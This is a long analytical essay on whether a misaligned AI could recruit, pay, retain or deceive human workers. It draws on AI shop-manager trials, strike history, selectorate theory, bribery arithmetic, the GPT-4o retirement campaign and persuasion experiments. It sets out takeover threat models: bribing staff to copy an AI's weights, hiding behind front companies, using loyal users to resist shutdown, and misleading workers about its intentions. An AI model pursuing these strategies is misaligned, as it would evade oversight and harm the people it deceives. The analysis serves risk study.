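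The evidence that AI can interview well is stronger. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes a study of 70,000 job applicants by the economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel. Applicants interviewed by an AI voice agent were more likely to get an offer and to stay in the job than those interviewed by a human recruiter. An AI can hold thousands of interviews at once, so choosing among applicants for ordinary jobs need not take much longer than finding them.

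However, neither Luna nor Mona had to persuade anyone to trust an AI to pay them. Andon Labs legally employed the shop's staff and guaranteed their wages. It also reserved the right to step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. An AI that recruited in secret would have to find a company willing to do all this, or set one up under someone else's name.

The managers were worse at managing than at hiring. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported after less than two weeks that Luna had made mistakes with staff schedules. Mona often messaged the baristas when they were off duty, according to PC Gamer, and on some days forgot to order bread, so the café had no sandwiches. *5th May 2026* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs even though the café had no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested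 the high-speed oven, and the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode.

In August Luna fired an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Under the handbook Luna had written, three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days would lead to a written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. But the handbook had dropped out of its working memory, so Luna kept forgiving the employee. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its rules and to think about whether this person was "really the right fit", according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that Luna first proposed a formal warning and then dismissal. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*.

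Andon Labs said this was the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human employee, and admitted that it had to remind Luna to act. The prompt was more than a reminder, because asking whether the employee was really the right fit suggested the answer. But AI managers may not stay this slow. Luna was slow because of a lost document and its own leniency, and both are easy to change. When the company replayed the situation with other models, the most advanced ones also chose to fire the employee, while weaker ones hesitated more.

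Firing a worker doesn't show that an AI can replace one, though, and these businesses are a poor test of how well an AI copes when workers leave, because either one would have lost very little if its staff had walked out for a week. The shop's balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,200 by the time of the firing. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), relaying a September SFGATE report, says in its headline that the shop had no customers. The café had sold a little over $5,700 of food and drink by early May and had less than $5,000 left of its original budget, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*.

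### The air traffic controllers' strike of 1981

The American air traffic controllers are a much harder case, because their employer lost a lot when they walked out. On August 3, 1981, about 13,000 of them went on strike for higher pay and a shorter week. They had good reason to think nobody could replace them, since a new controller needed months at a training academy and then years of practice at a particular tower or center. Airliners also could not fly safely without controllers.

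Federal law barred government employees from striking, and President Reagan gave the striking air traffic controllers 48 hours to return. On August 5, 1981, he dismissed the 11,345 who had not, and the government barred them from working as controllers again, a ban that lasted until 1993. In October 1981, their union lost its legal right to represent anyone.

The government staffed the towers with about 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who had not joined the strike and 900 military controllers. Many of the supervisors had been controllers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran the system, had also prepared a plan before the strike, under which it ordered airlines to cut their schedules at the busiest airports and spaced the remaining planes farther apart. Roughly half of the usual flights operated at first, and soon about 80 percent did.

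Tens of thousands of people applied for the vacant jobs. Most of the service came back within weeks. The FAA expected to restore its staffing within two years, but rebuilding the experienced workforce took about a decade. The union was right about how long it takes to train a controller, but it wrongly assumed that the government would need a full set of trained controllers to keep most planes flying.

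A dependent AI could prepare for a strike in similar ways. It could keep former technicians on call, pay contractors to learn the equipment and decide in advance which computing jobs to stop first. It might find it easier to cut back than the FAA did, since a data center can drop half its work without stranding passengers. But the government also had 900 military controllers who already did nearly the same job, while no army keeps a reserve of people who can repair the machines that print the most advanced chips. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes those machines, and its own engineers do much of the servicing.

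The strike also cost airlines tens of millions of dollars a day in the early weeks, and the government chose to accept those costs on the country's behalf rather than give in. Workers can therefore have a lot of leverage and still lose if the other side is willing to bear the costs.

### A worked example

Multiplying the daily loss by the replacement time gives an estimate of leverage. Suppose a company runs both a warehouse, where 200 people load and unload trucks, and a factory, where five specialists maintain a machine that every product passes through.

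| | 200 warehouse hands | 5 equipment specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per day if they all stop | $50,000 | $400,000 |
| Days to find and choose replacements | 3 | 10 |
| Days to train them | 1 | 170 |
| Replacement time | 4 days | 180 days |
| Leverage of the group | $200,000 | $72 million |
| Leverage per person | $1,000 | $14.4 million |

The daily loss from the specialists is eight times as large, but their leverage is 360 times as large, mostly because they take longer to replace.

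Suppose that an AI takes over recruitment and finds replacements for both groups instantly. The warehouse hands' replacement time falls from four days to one, which cuts their leverage by three-quarters, to $50,000. The specialists' replacement time falls only from 180 days to 170, which leaves them with $68 million in leverage. A site like RentAHuman, if it worked perfectly, would therefore seriously threaten the warehouse hands' bargaining position but barely affect the specialists'.

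The controllers' strike shows why $72 million is still too high. It assumes that the company loses the full $400,000 every day until the new specialists are ready. Suppose instead that after ten days some retired specialists and a supervisor get the machine running at 70 percent. The loss is then $400,000 a day for 10 days and $120,000 a day for the other 170:

10 × $400,000 + 170 × $120,000 = $24.4 million

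This is about a third of the first estimate. In general, adding up each day's loss is better than multiplying, because the loss usually changes over time.

The loss may also start late. If the machine can run for 60 days before it needs a specialist, and no retired specialists come back, the company loses output on only 120 of the 180 days, or $48 million. If it can run for 200 days, the replacements are ready before it needs one, and the specialists have no leverage. Chip engineers would have almost no leverage over an AI that only wanted to keep its existing chips running.

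### Can AI instruction shorten training?

Training takes up 170 of the specialists' 180 days, so an AI that wanted to weaken them would have to shorten the training. One way is to give workers instructions through an earpiece, and there is evidence from office work that something similar can help. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents, some of whom had an AI assistant that suggested replies in customer chats. New agents gained the most. Those with two months of experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months of experience and no assistant.

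If AI instruction also cut the specialists' training time by two-thirds, from 170 days to 57, their replacement time would fall to 67 days and their leverage to about $27 million. They would still have more than a hundred times the leverage of the warehouse hands.

But there is good reason to doubt that the result carries over. The assistant had learned from records of past chats, including those of the best agents, and a chat records everything the agent does to help the customer. In a repair, by contrast, a technician may notice that a pump sounds wrong, or know that one valve needs a little more force than the manual recommends, without ever writing it down. People often can't explain such tacit knowledge even when they try.

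The sociologist Harry Collins found an example in the early 1970s, when he studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. The design had been published and the scientists were experts, but none of them got the laser to work from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. Even with that contact, some attempts failed for reasons nobody could identify.

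Chip factories have this problem on a much larger scale. Intel had so much trouble moving its processes from one plant to another that it adopted a policy called Copy Exactly and built new plants to match old ones down to small details of the equipment. The policy makes sense if even the engineers can't be sure which details matter.

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, reported the same difficulty in Arizona. In 2023 it said its first plant there would start production in 2025 rather than 2024 because too few workers had the skills to install the equipment, though local construction unions disputed this. TSMC sent experienced technicians from Taiwan, and production began around the end of 2024. The skills could therefore be transferred fairly quickly with help from people who already had them, but those people would be missing in a walkout.

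An AI might recover some of this knowledge by itself. Machines in a modern chip plant record a huge number of measurements, and an AI could search them for patterns that engineers know only by feel. It could also experiment, as Cotra suggests. But a wafer takes about three months to pass through an advanced plant. If a wrong setting shows up only in the finished chip, ten attempts in a row would take two and a half years, however fast the AI thinks. It could save time by testing many settings at once and by measuring wafers partway through, but this would help least with faults that appear only after months of use.

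The AI would learn faster while the engineers were still at work. It could watch them through cameras, ask why they had changed a setting and compare their answers with what the machine did next. A company has ordinary reasons to arrange this, since engineers retire and machines break down at night. An engineer who spends a year explaining repairs to an AI assistant may find her job much easier, but she will also be quicker to replace.

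## Can an AI buy its workers' loyalty?

Skilled workers take so long to replace that an AI might prefer to pay them to stay. Roman emperors did this with the Praetorian Guard, the troops who protected them but sometimes killed them. After the guard made Claudius emperor in AD 41, he gave each man 15,000 sesterces, about five years' pay. In 193 the guard murdered the emperor Pertinax and let two senators bid for the throne. Didius Julianus won by promising every guardsman 25,000 sesterces. About nine weeks later, as a rival general marched on Rome, the guards abandoned Julianus and a soldier killed him.

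Julianus could afford to buy the throne from the Praetorian Guard, which had several thousand men. He needed the frontier legions to keep it, and they had about 150,000. Paying every legionary as much as a guardsman would have cost more than the empire collected in a year.

### A few supporters or many

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) explains how the number of supporters a ruler needs affects how she rewards them. In this account, known as selectorate theory, the selectorate (S) is everyone with a say in who rules, such as the senior officers in a military regime. The winning coalition (W) is the smallest number of them whose support keeps the ruler in power.

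Suppose a ruler has $1,000, which she can split among her supporters or spend on a public good worth $20 to everyone in the country. If she needs 10 supporters, each can get $100, and they will prefer the cash. If she needs more than 50, each share falls below $20, and they will prefer the public good. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, found this pattern across Tanzanian districts. The government favored goods such as maize vouchers where the president needed fewer supporters, and health care and electricity for homes where he needed more.

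Suppose an AI has $10 billion a year to spend on its workers. It could pay 4,000 workers $2.5 million each, but 40 million workers would get only $250 each. If the same money could instead fund medical research worth $1,000 to everyone alive, the 40 million would prefer the research.

But the research would not get anyone to work, because a grid operator benefits from a new medicine whether or not she turns up for her shift. In selectorate theory, public goods help a ruler because supporters are choosing between the ruler and a challenger, but an operator deciding whether to quit isn't making that choice. Curing diseases might make people less eager to shut the AI down, but it would still have to pay 40 million workers.

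Rulers rarely had to buy their workers' loyalty. They bought the loyalty of soldiers and officials, who then forced everyone else to work or pay taxes. An AI without an army would have to pay for the loyalty of ordinary workers, such as miners, as well as that of its guards.

The theory also explains why supporters may stay loyal for modest pay. Someone who deserts to a challenger can't be sure he will need her after he wins. In the model, her chance of a place in his coalition is W/S. If a ruler needs 10 supporters (W) out of a selectorate of 1,000 (S), a deserter has a 1 percent chance of keeping her privileges.

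This threat would work on people who follow instructions through an earpiece, since almost anyone could take their place, but it would work badly on specialists. If 1,000 people can service a certain machine and the plant needs 800 of them, the formula gives an engineer an 80 percent chance of keeping her job after people take the plant back from the AI. The comparison is loose because Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that all supporters are interchangeable, but it suggests that an AI would have to pay the most to the people who are hardest to replace.

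### One act or years of work

Paying someone for a single act can cost far less than paying them for years of reliable work. The invented figures below are for a site where 500 people run a data center and its power station.

| | One act | Ten years of work |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI gets | A copy of a protected file | Power, cooling and repairs |
| People who must agree | 1 of the 500 | 450 of the 500 |
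| Pay per person | $1 million, once | $200,000 a year |
| Total | $1 million | $900 million |

The number of people who must agree matters even more than the total. Suppose each employee has a 1 percent chance of accepting the bribe. If the AI could ask all 500, the chance that at least one would accept would be over 99 percent. But on average only five would accept, which is too few to run the site.

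Even a single act is hard to buy if people report the offer. Suppose the AI asks one employee at a time, and each has a 1 percent chance of accepting and a 10 percent chance of telling the police. The chance that someone accepts before anyone reports it is then only about 9 percent. In 2020 a Russian man offered an employee at Tesla's factory in Nevada $1 million to install malicious software on the company's network. The employee told Tesla, and the FBI arrested the man. In 2025, however, criminals bribed a few overseas customer-service workers at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, into copying customers' data.

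A dependent AI needs the ten years of work, but the cost may be less of an obstacle than it looks. An AI that ran a profitable company could pay the staff out of sales, as any employer does, and competition between suppliers might bring the price down. However, ordinary pay only gets people to come to work while they have no strong reason to stay away, and the site in the table stops if 51 of them find such a reason.

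A single betrayal can still change who is in danger. In June 1098, after a siege of more than seven months, a man named Firouz, who commanded one of Antioch's towers, let the crusaders climb in at night. The crusader leader Bohemond had promised him riches. Within days a Muslim army surrounded the city, and Firouz couldn't feed the crusaders starving inside it. In the same way, a bribed technician might copy an AI's weights to a computer beyond its developer's control, but the AI would still need someone to keep the power on.

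### When would workers believe a promise?

An AI short of money could offer its workers a share of its future wealth. Claimants to a throne have often recruited followers this way, and the followers had to ask what reason the claimant would have to pay them once he had won. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which a party can't make a believable promise because it will later gain by breaking it.

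In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, the economist Myerson (2008) works out when followers should believe their ruler. He imagines an island that gives its ruler an income of 90 a year. A challenger arrives about once every five years, and the ruler needs captains to fight him off. Each battle costs a captain 5, and the side with more captains is more likely to win.

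If both sides have 30 captains, each has an even chance. The lowest yearly income that makes fighting worthwhile for a captain is then

5 × (0.05 + 0.2) ÷ 0.5 = 2.5

where 5 is the cost of a battle, 0.05 is the rate at which people discount future income, 0.2 is the expected number of challenges a year and 0.5 is the chance of winning. The ruler pays his 30 captains 75 in all and keeps 15.

In peacetime, continuing to pay the captains is worth 100 to him, counting all his future income and the risk of defeat. Stopping is worth 360, because he can keep the full 90 a year until the next challenger removes him. The captains can calculate this too, so none of them will fight for him in the first place.

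Myerson's solution is a court, where the captains meet and learn how the ruler treats each of them. If they would all turn on him for cheating one of them, and could depose him at once, he gains nothing by cheating, so he will pay. He can recruit an army only by giving it the power to overthrow him. A ruler who deals with each captain separately does much worse, because the other captains don't find out when he cheats one. In this example, such a ruler can't credibly recruit anyone once his rivals have more than about 12 captains.

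An AI that spoke to each worker through a private earpiece could make its promises more believable by letting the workers compare what it told them, but then they could also plan a strike. To believe the promises, they would also need real power over the AI, such as an off switch it couldn't disable. Similarly, Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions restrain a dictator only if they give other elites access to the state, which strengthens his potential challengers. A misaligned AI would be reluctant to give anyone that kind of power over it.

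Even a court can't protect a reward that comes due after the AI has stopped needing people. Suppose an AI promises an engineer $10 million, payable once robots can run her plant. By then a walkout by every worker in the world would not hurt the AI, and if it controlled its own defenses, the workers could not remove it from power either.

According to Thucydides, Sparta made a promise of this kind during its war with Athens. It invited the helots, the bound laborers who farmed its land, to pick out the men who had served it best in battle, and promised to free them. About 2,000 came forward, put on garlands and went round the temples in celebration. The Spartans then killed them, reasoning that the men who thought they most deserved freedom were the most likely to rebel. Some historians doubt the story. A few years later, when Sparta still needed soldiers, it did free the helots who had fought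 in the north under its general Brasidas.

A ruler who expects to need more followers has a reason to pay those who have already helped him. Myerson discusses Xenophon's account of Cyrus the Great, who built the Persian Empire partly on a reputation for rewarding his captains generously after a victory. An AI could build such a reputation too, so its promise of a bonus next year might be quite believable if it would still need other workers then and they could see whether it paid. The $10 million promised to the engineer is different because nobody whose help the AI needed would see whether it paid. She would get the money only if the AI cared about her or about keeping its word, in which case it would be at least partly aligned with people. If she thought the chance of that was 2 percent, she should prefer $250,000 in cash today.

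Cash reverses the problem, since she could take the $250,000 and quit. Regular wages limit the risk for both sides, because neither is owed more than a few weeks of work or pay. But they are a poor way to buy loyalty in a crisis, when workers may care much more about the outcome than about next month's pay.

Escrow, in which a bank or another third party holds the money until the worker has done the work, would protect both her and the AI if either backed out. But it only works if the bank survives, the money keeps its value, and a court can make the bank pay. If an AI planned to overthrow the government, its success could make the money it offered her worthless.

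### Contracts with an AI

An AI also can't open an escrow account in its own name, because it isn't a legal person. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) describes legal persons as entities, such as corporations, that can make contracts, own property, sue and be sued. If an AI broke its promise to the engineer, she would have nobody to sue unless a company or a person had guaranteed the deal. The AI would own nothing that a court could seize, and it couldn't sue her if she took the payment and did no work. No court would enforce a deal to help with a crime anyway.

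In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2024) propose to change this by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims (lawsuits over harm). Their concern is human safety rather than the AI's welfare. In their simplest model, people and a misaligned AI each choose whether to attack the other. If neither attacks, each side gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, even though both would get more if neither did.

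Trade can change this result by making peace more valuable. If years of trade added, say, 2,500 to what each side got from peace, peace would be worth 5,500 and neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful partner. Attacking would still be the best response to an attack, so each side would also need a reason to expect peace. Salib and Goldstein think many small deals can provide one. Being cheated once would do either side little harm, and both can see the gains from further trade, much as economic ties discourage war between states.

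Courts can enforce an AI's contracts with its workers more easily than a treaty in which it promises never to attack. No court could do anything about a successful attack, but a court can order an AI to pay for last month's repairs, provided that the AI has money and the court still functions. Enforceable contracts would therefore help workers rely on a promise that they can already partly believe, because the payment comes due while the AI still needs them.

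As Mohseni (2026) notes in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Salib and Goldstein themselves say their argument leaves out the most capable AIs, which might have no use for people and risk nothing by attacking them. Before that point, an AI that is growing stronger may be unable to make a credible promise to keep today's terms.

Letting an AI own money would have mixed effects on its workers' leverage. The AI could hire people openly and save enough to outlast a strike, but a court could also freeze its accounts, which nobody can do to an AI that owns nothing. Whether this is good for people overall depends on whether the courts would remain independent of an AI with a lot of money to spend.

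### People who are loyal without pay

Some people are already loyal to an AI that has never paid them. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed its predecessor, GPT-4o, for most users. Thousands protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of them wanted more time to move their work to the new model and preferred the old one's "conversational style and warmth".

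*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the August protest. About 27 percent expressed an attachment to GPT-4o, for instance as a friend, and about 13 percent described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they may not represent other users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) gathered 61,846 posts in 38 languages from the eight months to March 2026 and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model, to sort them. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust or a relationship with it, and 28 percent the lack of an equal alternative.

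OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026, and this time it didn't reverse the decision. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. Campaigners replied that ChatGPT had kept switching people to GPT-5 and that free users could not choose GPT-4o at all. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1 percent was probably several hundred thousand people. But losing them would do the company little harm, so these users had little leverage.

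The campaign to save GPT-4o was still going in October. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that the main petition had 23,930 signatures and that the campaign's only victory was the reversal of August 2025. On February 28, a little over thirty people held a vigil with hundreds of paper cranes outside OpenAI's offices in San Francisco.

These people defended an AI for free, and many had been paying to use it. Supporters like these could help a misaligned AI if its developer wanted to shut it down. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement.

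The campaign is much weaker evidence that people would work for an AI. Posting and signing petitions take minutes, whereas a power station needs operators every night for years. The petition had roughly 800 signatures for each person at the vigil, although most signers lived too far away to come. The users also wanted to keep something the model gave them, such as company or help with their writing. A night shift at a substation offers neither, unless the AI keeps the operator company while she works. Nobody has measured how many of the campaigners could run a substation.

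Their loyalty was to one model and didn't transfer to its successor. Lai quotes a student who told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". An AI that replaced itself with a better version might have to earn its human friends' loyalty again.

Later studies have looked at attachment more closely, but none measures willingness to do a job. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes an experiment in which people who talked to an AI that sought a relationship became more interested in having AI companions in future, by about 6 percentage points. The experiment also tested attachment by letting participants stay to say goodbye to the AI. This is a better test than a post because participants had to give up time, though only a little.

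There is some evidence about AI bosses, but it comes from people imagining one. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) discusses agents that would stand in for human managers. One participant said that most people work "just to earn a wage" and would hate an agent that kept giving them orders. An easygoing AI manager might be better received, as Luna's forgiveness of a late employee suggests, but employees who find it pleasant to work for won't necessarily stay through a crisis.

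An AI could also appeal to people's wish to look after it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that AI companions draw on the instinct to give care as well as the wish to receive it. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users said they felt responsible for their companions' well-being because the companions often expressed needs. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love.

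A dependent AI could truthfully tell its technicians that it needs them. Nurses who consider a strike know how hard it is to walk out on patients who depend on them. By Emerson's rule, the AI's need gives a technician power over it, but if she has come to care about the AI, that need may also be her reason for staying at work.

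## Can workers be kept from knowing whom they serve?

A technician who stays at work because she has come to care about an AI at least knows that it is an AI, but someone it hired through a website might not. Slaves and serfs usually knew whom they served. A serf might never meet the lord whose land he farmed, but he knew the lord's name and knew the bailiff who collected the dues. Workers can't refuse to serve an AI if they don't know they work for it, so an AI that hid behind ordinary companies could keep them from using their leverage and would not have to pay them extra.

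But people in the past could be wrong about whom they were following. In 1773 a Cossack named Emelian Pugachev announced on Russia's southeastern frontier that he was Tsar Peter III, whom supporters of Catherine the Great had killed eleven years earlier. He promised the serfs their freedom, and tens of thousands of people joined his revolt. The revolt continued after Catherine's government published his real name. Some of the Cossacks closest to him had known or guessed that he was an impostor and followed him anyway, because they wanted what he offered.

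### Three kinds of ignorance

A worker may not know who her employer is, what her work is for, or what the employer intends to do later. Hiding one of these facts prevents her from refusing only if she would have refused because of that fact.

Suppose a government learns that an AI is dangerous and asks everyone to stop working for it. An electrician works for a maintenance firm that the AI secretly controls. She may agree with the government and still go to work, because she doesn't know that the request applies to her. Workers can't boycott an employer if they don't know they work for it. But she could still refuse a job that looked wrong no matter who ordered it, such as cutting off power to a hospital.

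Workers who don't know the purpose of their work can't make that second kind of refusal, and even a huge workforce can be kept from knowing. During the Second World War, tens of thousands of people worked in the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that enriched uranium for the first atomic bombs. Many were young women trained to keep the needles on a panel of dials within a certain range. Most of the workers learned what the plants were for in August 1945, from the news about Hiroshima. Until then, they knew they were working for the American war effort, but they couldn't object to building an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who knew the purpose of his work at Los Alamos, left the project in late 1944 after hearing that Germany had given up on a bomb of its own. Hardly any of his colleagues followed him, so people who know the purpose of their work may well carry on with it.

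The helots whom Sparta promised to free knew who their masters were and what they were volunteering for, but were wrong about what the Spartans intended. Similarly, a woman who assembles robots might know that an AI runs the factory and that the robots will replace people, yet believe that the AI will treat people well afterwards. Ignorance of the AI's intentions is the hardest kind to correct, because the AI's own developers may share it. It also prevents the most refusals, since people who would never knowingly help a hostile AI will work for one they think is friendly.

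### People who didn't know they worked for Russian intelligence

A Russian campaign in Europe is the closest human precedent for an AI that hires strangers under a false identity. Since 2022, Russian intelligence services have recruited people, mainly online, to carry out sabotage and vandalism for money. ICCT, a counter-terrorism research center in The Hague, keeps a count of known cases with the think tank GLOBSEC. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) updates the count to 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026, with 172 participants.

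About 95 percent of these people had no formal tie to Russian intelligence. Money was the main motive, and all but one of those who sympathized with the Kremlin also did it for the pay. Euractiv's *How money drives Russia’s sabotage campaign in Europe* (2026) also concludes that recruiters attract them with money and not ideology.

The recruits varied widely in how much they knew. Twenty-five were 21 or younger, and this group often did not know who the real client was. Recruiters also approached far-right extremists under false pretenses. Of the 26 recruits who clearly supported the Kremlin, all but one knew they were acting for Russian intelligence. These supporters often received several thousand euros, which ICCT attributes to their willingness to attempt more sophisticated attacks. It seems that recruiters could deceive people into running simple errands but relied more on people who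 knew the truth for difficult work.

These figures may be too high or too low. Defendants have a good reason to claim they didn't know whom they were working for. But people who ran an errand without knowing whom it was for, and whom the police never found, are missing from the count.

According to DW, the first version of the dataset had 110 incidents. Recruits carried out 89 of them, and the authorities foiled the other 21, or 19 percent. The researchers think the real number of foiled plots is significantly higher, because intelligence services don't always disclose them. The record on arrests is mixed. In September 2025 Serbia arrested eleven people over a series of provocations in France and Germany, but a twelfth, who had reportedly trained them, got away. Germany recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 and rarely identified who was behind them.

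A campaign like this can tolerate frequent failures. Even a failed attack spreads fear and uses up police time, as Kinga Redlowska, an expert on illicit finance, points out in The Times' *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026). A power station can't run with operators who fail at one shift in five. The recruits also worked only briefly. About half traveled to the target country for the job and left as soon as it was over, which permanent staff can't do.

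### What an AI has to disclose

An employer's identity is the easiest of the three facts to reveal by law. RentAHuman's labels don't reliably show whether an employer is an AI, and Luna, the AI shop manager, didn't tell some job candidates that it was one. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now bars providers from designing a system to behave as Luna did. They must build their systems so that people who deal with them directly learn, no later than first contact, that they are dealing with an AI.

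This duty began to apply on August 2, 2026 (Morgan Lewis, *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules*, 2026). An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus had come into force a week earlier and postponed several other parts of the Act, but not the duty for systems that interact with people, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* from AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. The amendment also gave providers of older systems until December 2, 2026, to add machine-readable marks to the content those systems generate, and that deadline has now passed (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). A company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*.

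The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply the duty to AI agents that manage correspondence or negotiate contracts. Such an agent should disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting, and should say that it is an AI whenever someone asks. An AI that phoned applicants for a job in a Stockholm café today would have to do all of this. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

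The duty also doesn't cover messages that a person has properly reviewed and sent as the main contact. An AI could therefore hire a whole workforce without telling any of the workers about itself, if one human recruiter read its letters and sent them in her own name. The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, which include many used in employment, would require employers to tell people when such a system makes or helps to make decisions about them. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new starting date for those rules as December 2, 2027. In the United States, a California law that took effect in 2019 forbids bots to pose as people online to influence a sale or a vote, which leaves out most of what an employer does.

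Article 50 doesn't require an AI to explain what a job is for or what it plans to do later. And a misaligned AI trying to hide would break the law. The law could even help it, because people who are used to AI systems announcing themselves may assume that a caller who doesn't is human. It would be safer to make every employer, human or not, prove who is behind it, so that failing to do so would be suspicious. The European Commission takes a small step in this direction by suggesting that AI agents carry electronic credentials that other people can verify.

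### Can an AI talk people into trusting it?

An AI that has admitted it is an AI can still mislead people about its intentions. The best evidence on how well it might do this comes from persuasion experiments, most of them about politics.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with one of 19 AI models that argued for it, and then rated it again. Agreement rose by an average of 9.4 points relative to a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would raise it by 15.9 points. In a follow-up on one model, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained a month later.

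In the same experiments, more persuasive AI was less accurate. About 30 percent of the AI's factual claims were wrong in the most persuasive conditions, compared with 16 percent on average. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point to its persuasiveness. That is mildly reassuring about an AI that studies its staff, but the models had only a few facts about each person, and an AI supervisor might have watched someone work for years.

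A political opinion has no correct answer, so these ratings can't show how often people come to believe something false. Liu, Salvi and colleagues used a quiz instead in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025). They recruited 1,242 people and paid some of them to answer ten questions, each with two possible answers. Most of the quiz takers chatted with a partner who pushed them toward one answer. The partner was either a person, who could earn a bonus for succeeding, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. Quiz takers knew their partner could be either.

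Quiz takers gave the answer Claude argued for 67.5 percent of the time, and the answer a human partner argued for 59.9 percent of the time. When that answer was wrong, they gave it 45.7 percent of the time with Claude and 35.4 percent with a human. But Claude's lead shrank by about one point with each question. After quiz takers had seen Claude argue for an answer they were confident was wrong, they went along with it 60.5 percent of the time, down from 72.6 percent. Agreement with human partners barely fell after the same experience. The quiz takers had evidently learned to distrust Claude, though it was still about as persuasive as a paid human.

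Until recently it was unclear whether AI was generally more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled earlier studies and found no overall difference. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models. It analyzed 18,978 conversations in which either an AI or a person tried to persuade someone who didn't know which it was. The human persuaders included professional charity canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than the canvassers did.

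The AI's advantage came from producing more text. It wrote almost 300 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. An AI speaking to a technician through an earpiece could not talk much faster than a person, so it might lose this advantage, although nobody has tested that.

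The share of the AI's claims that were false had almost no connection with whether people thought their partner had lied. Telling people they are talking to an AI may not help much, since the research Hackenburg and colleagues cite has not found that labeling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. A worker who received the disclosure Article 50 requires could be just as easy to mislead about the AI's plans.

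### From a changed opinion to years of work

A rating on a screen commits a person to nothing, so it is weak evidence of whether they would go to work every day for an employer that others called dangerous. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured behavior as well as opinions. AI models talked to people in Britain about real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required a name and email address. The two experiments had 14,779 participants, and in the second, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

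The AI versions that changed opinions the most did not gain the most signatures. The effect on signing was also strongest among people who already supported the cause. If this holds more widely, an AI could mobilize its existing admirers, such as the users who campaigned to save GPT-4o, more easily than it could recruit people who distrust it.

One task in the first experiment was a little like work. Participants could click on the screen up to 100 times to raise money for the organization behind the petition. Talking with the AI added an average of 2.3 clicks, but this effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one of the eight petitions.

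The effects also faded. In the debaters' study, the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. In another part of the study, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. When participants got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

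An AI employer could talk to its staff every day, so it might not matter that the effect of a single conversation wears off. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain it, and in the quiz, repetition weakened it. Over several years, a worker would also hear from her family, her colleagues and the news, and she would see whether the AI had kept its word.

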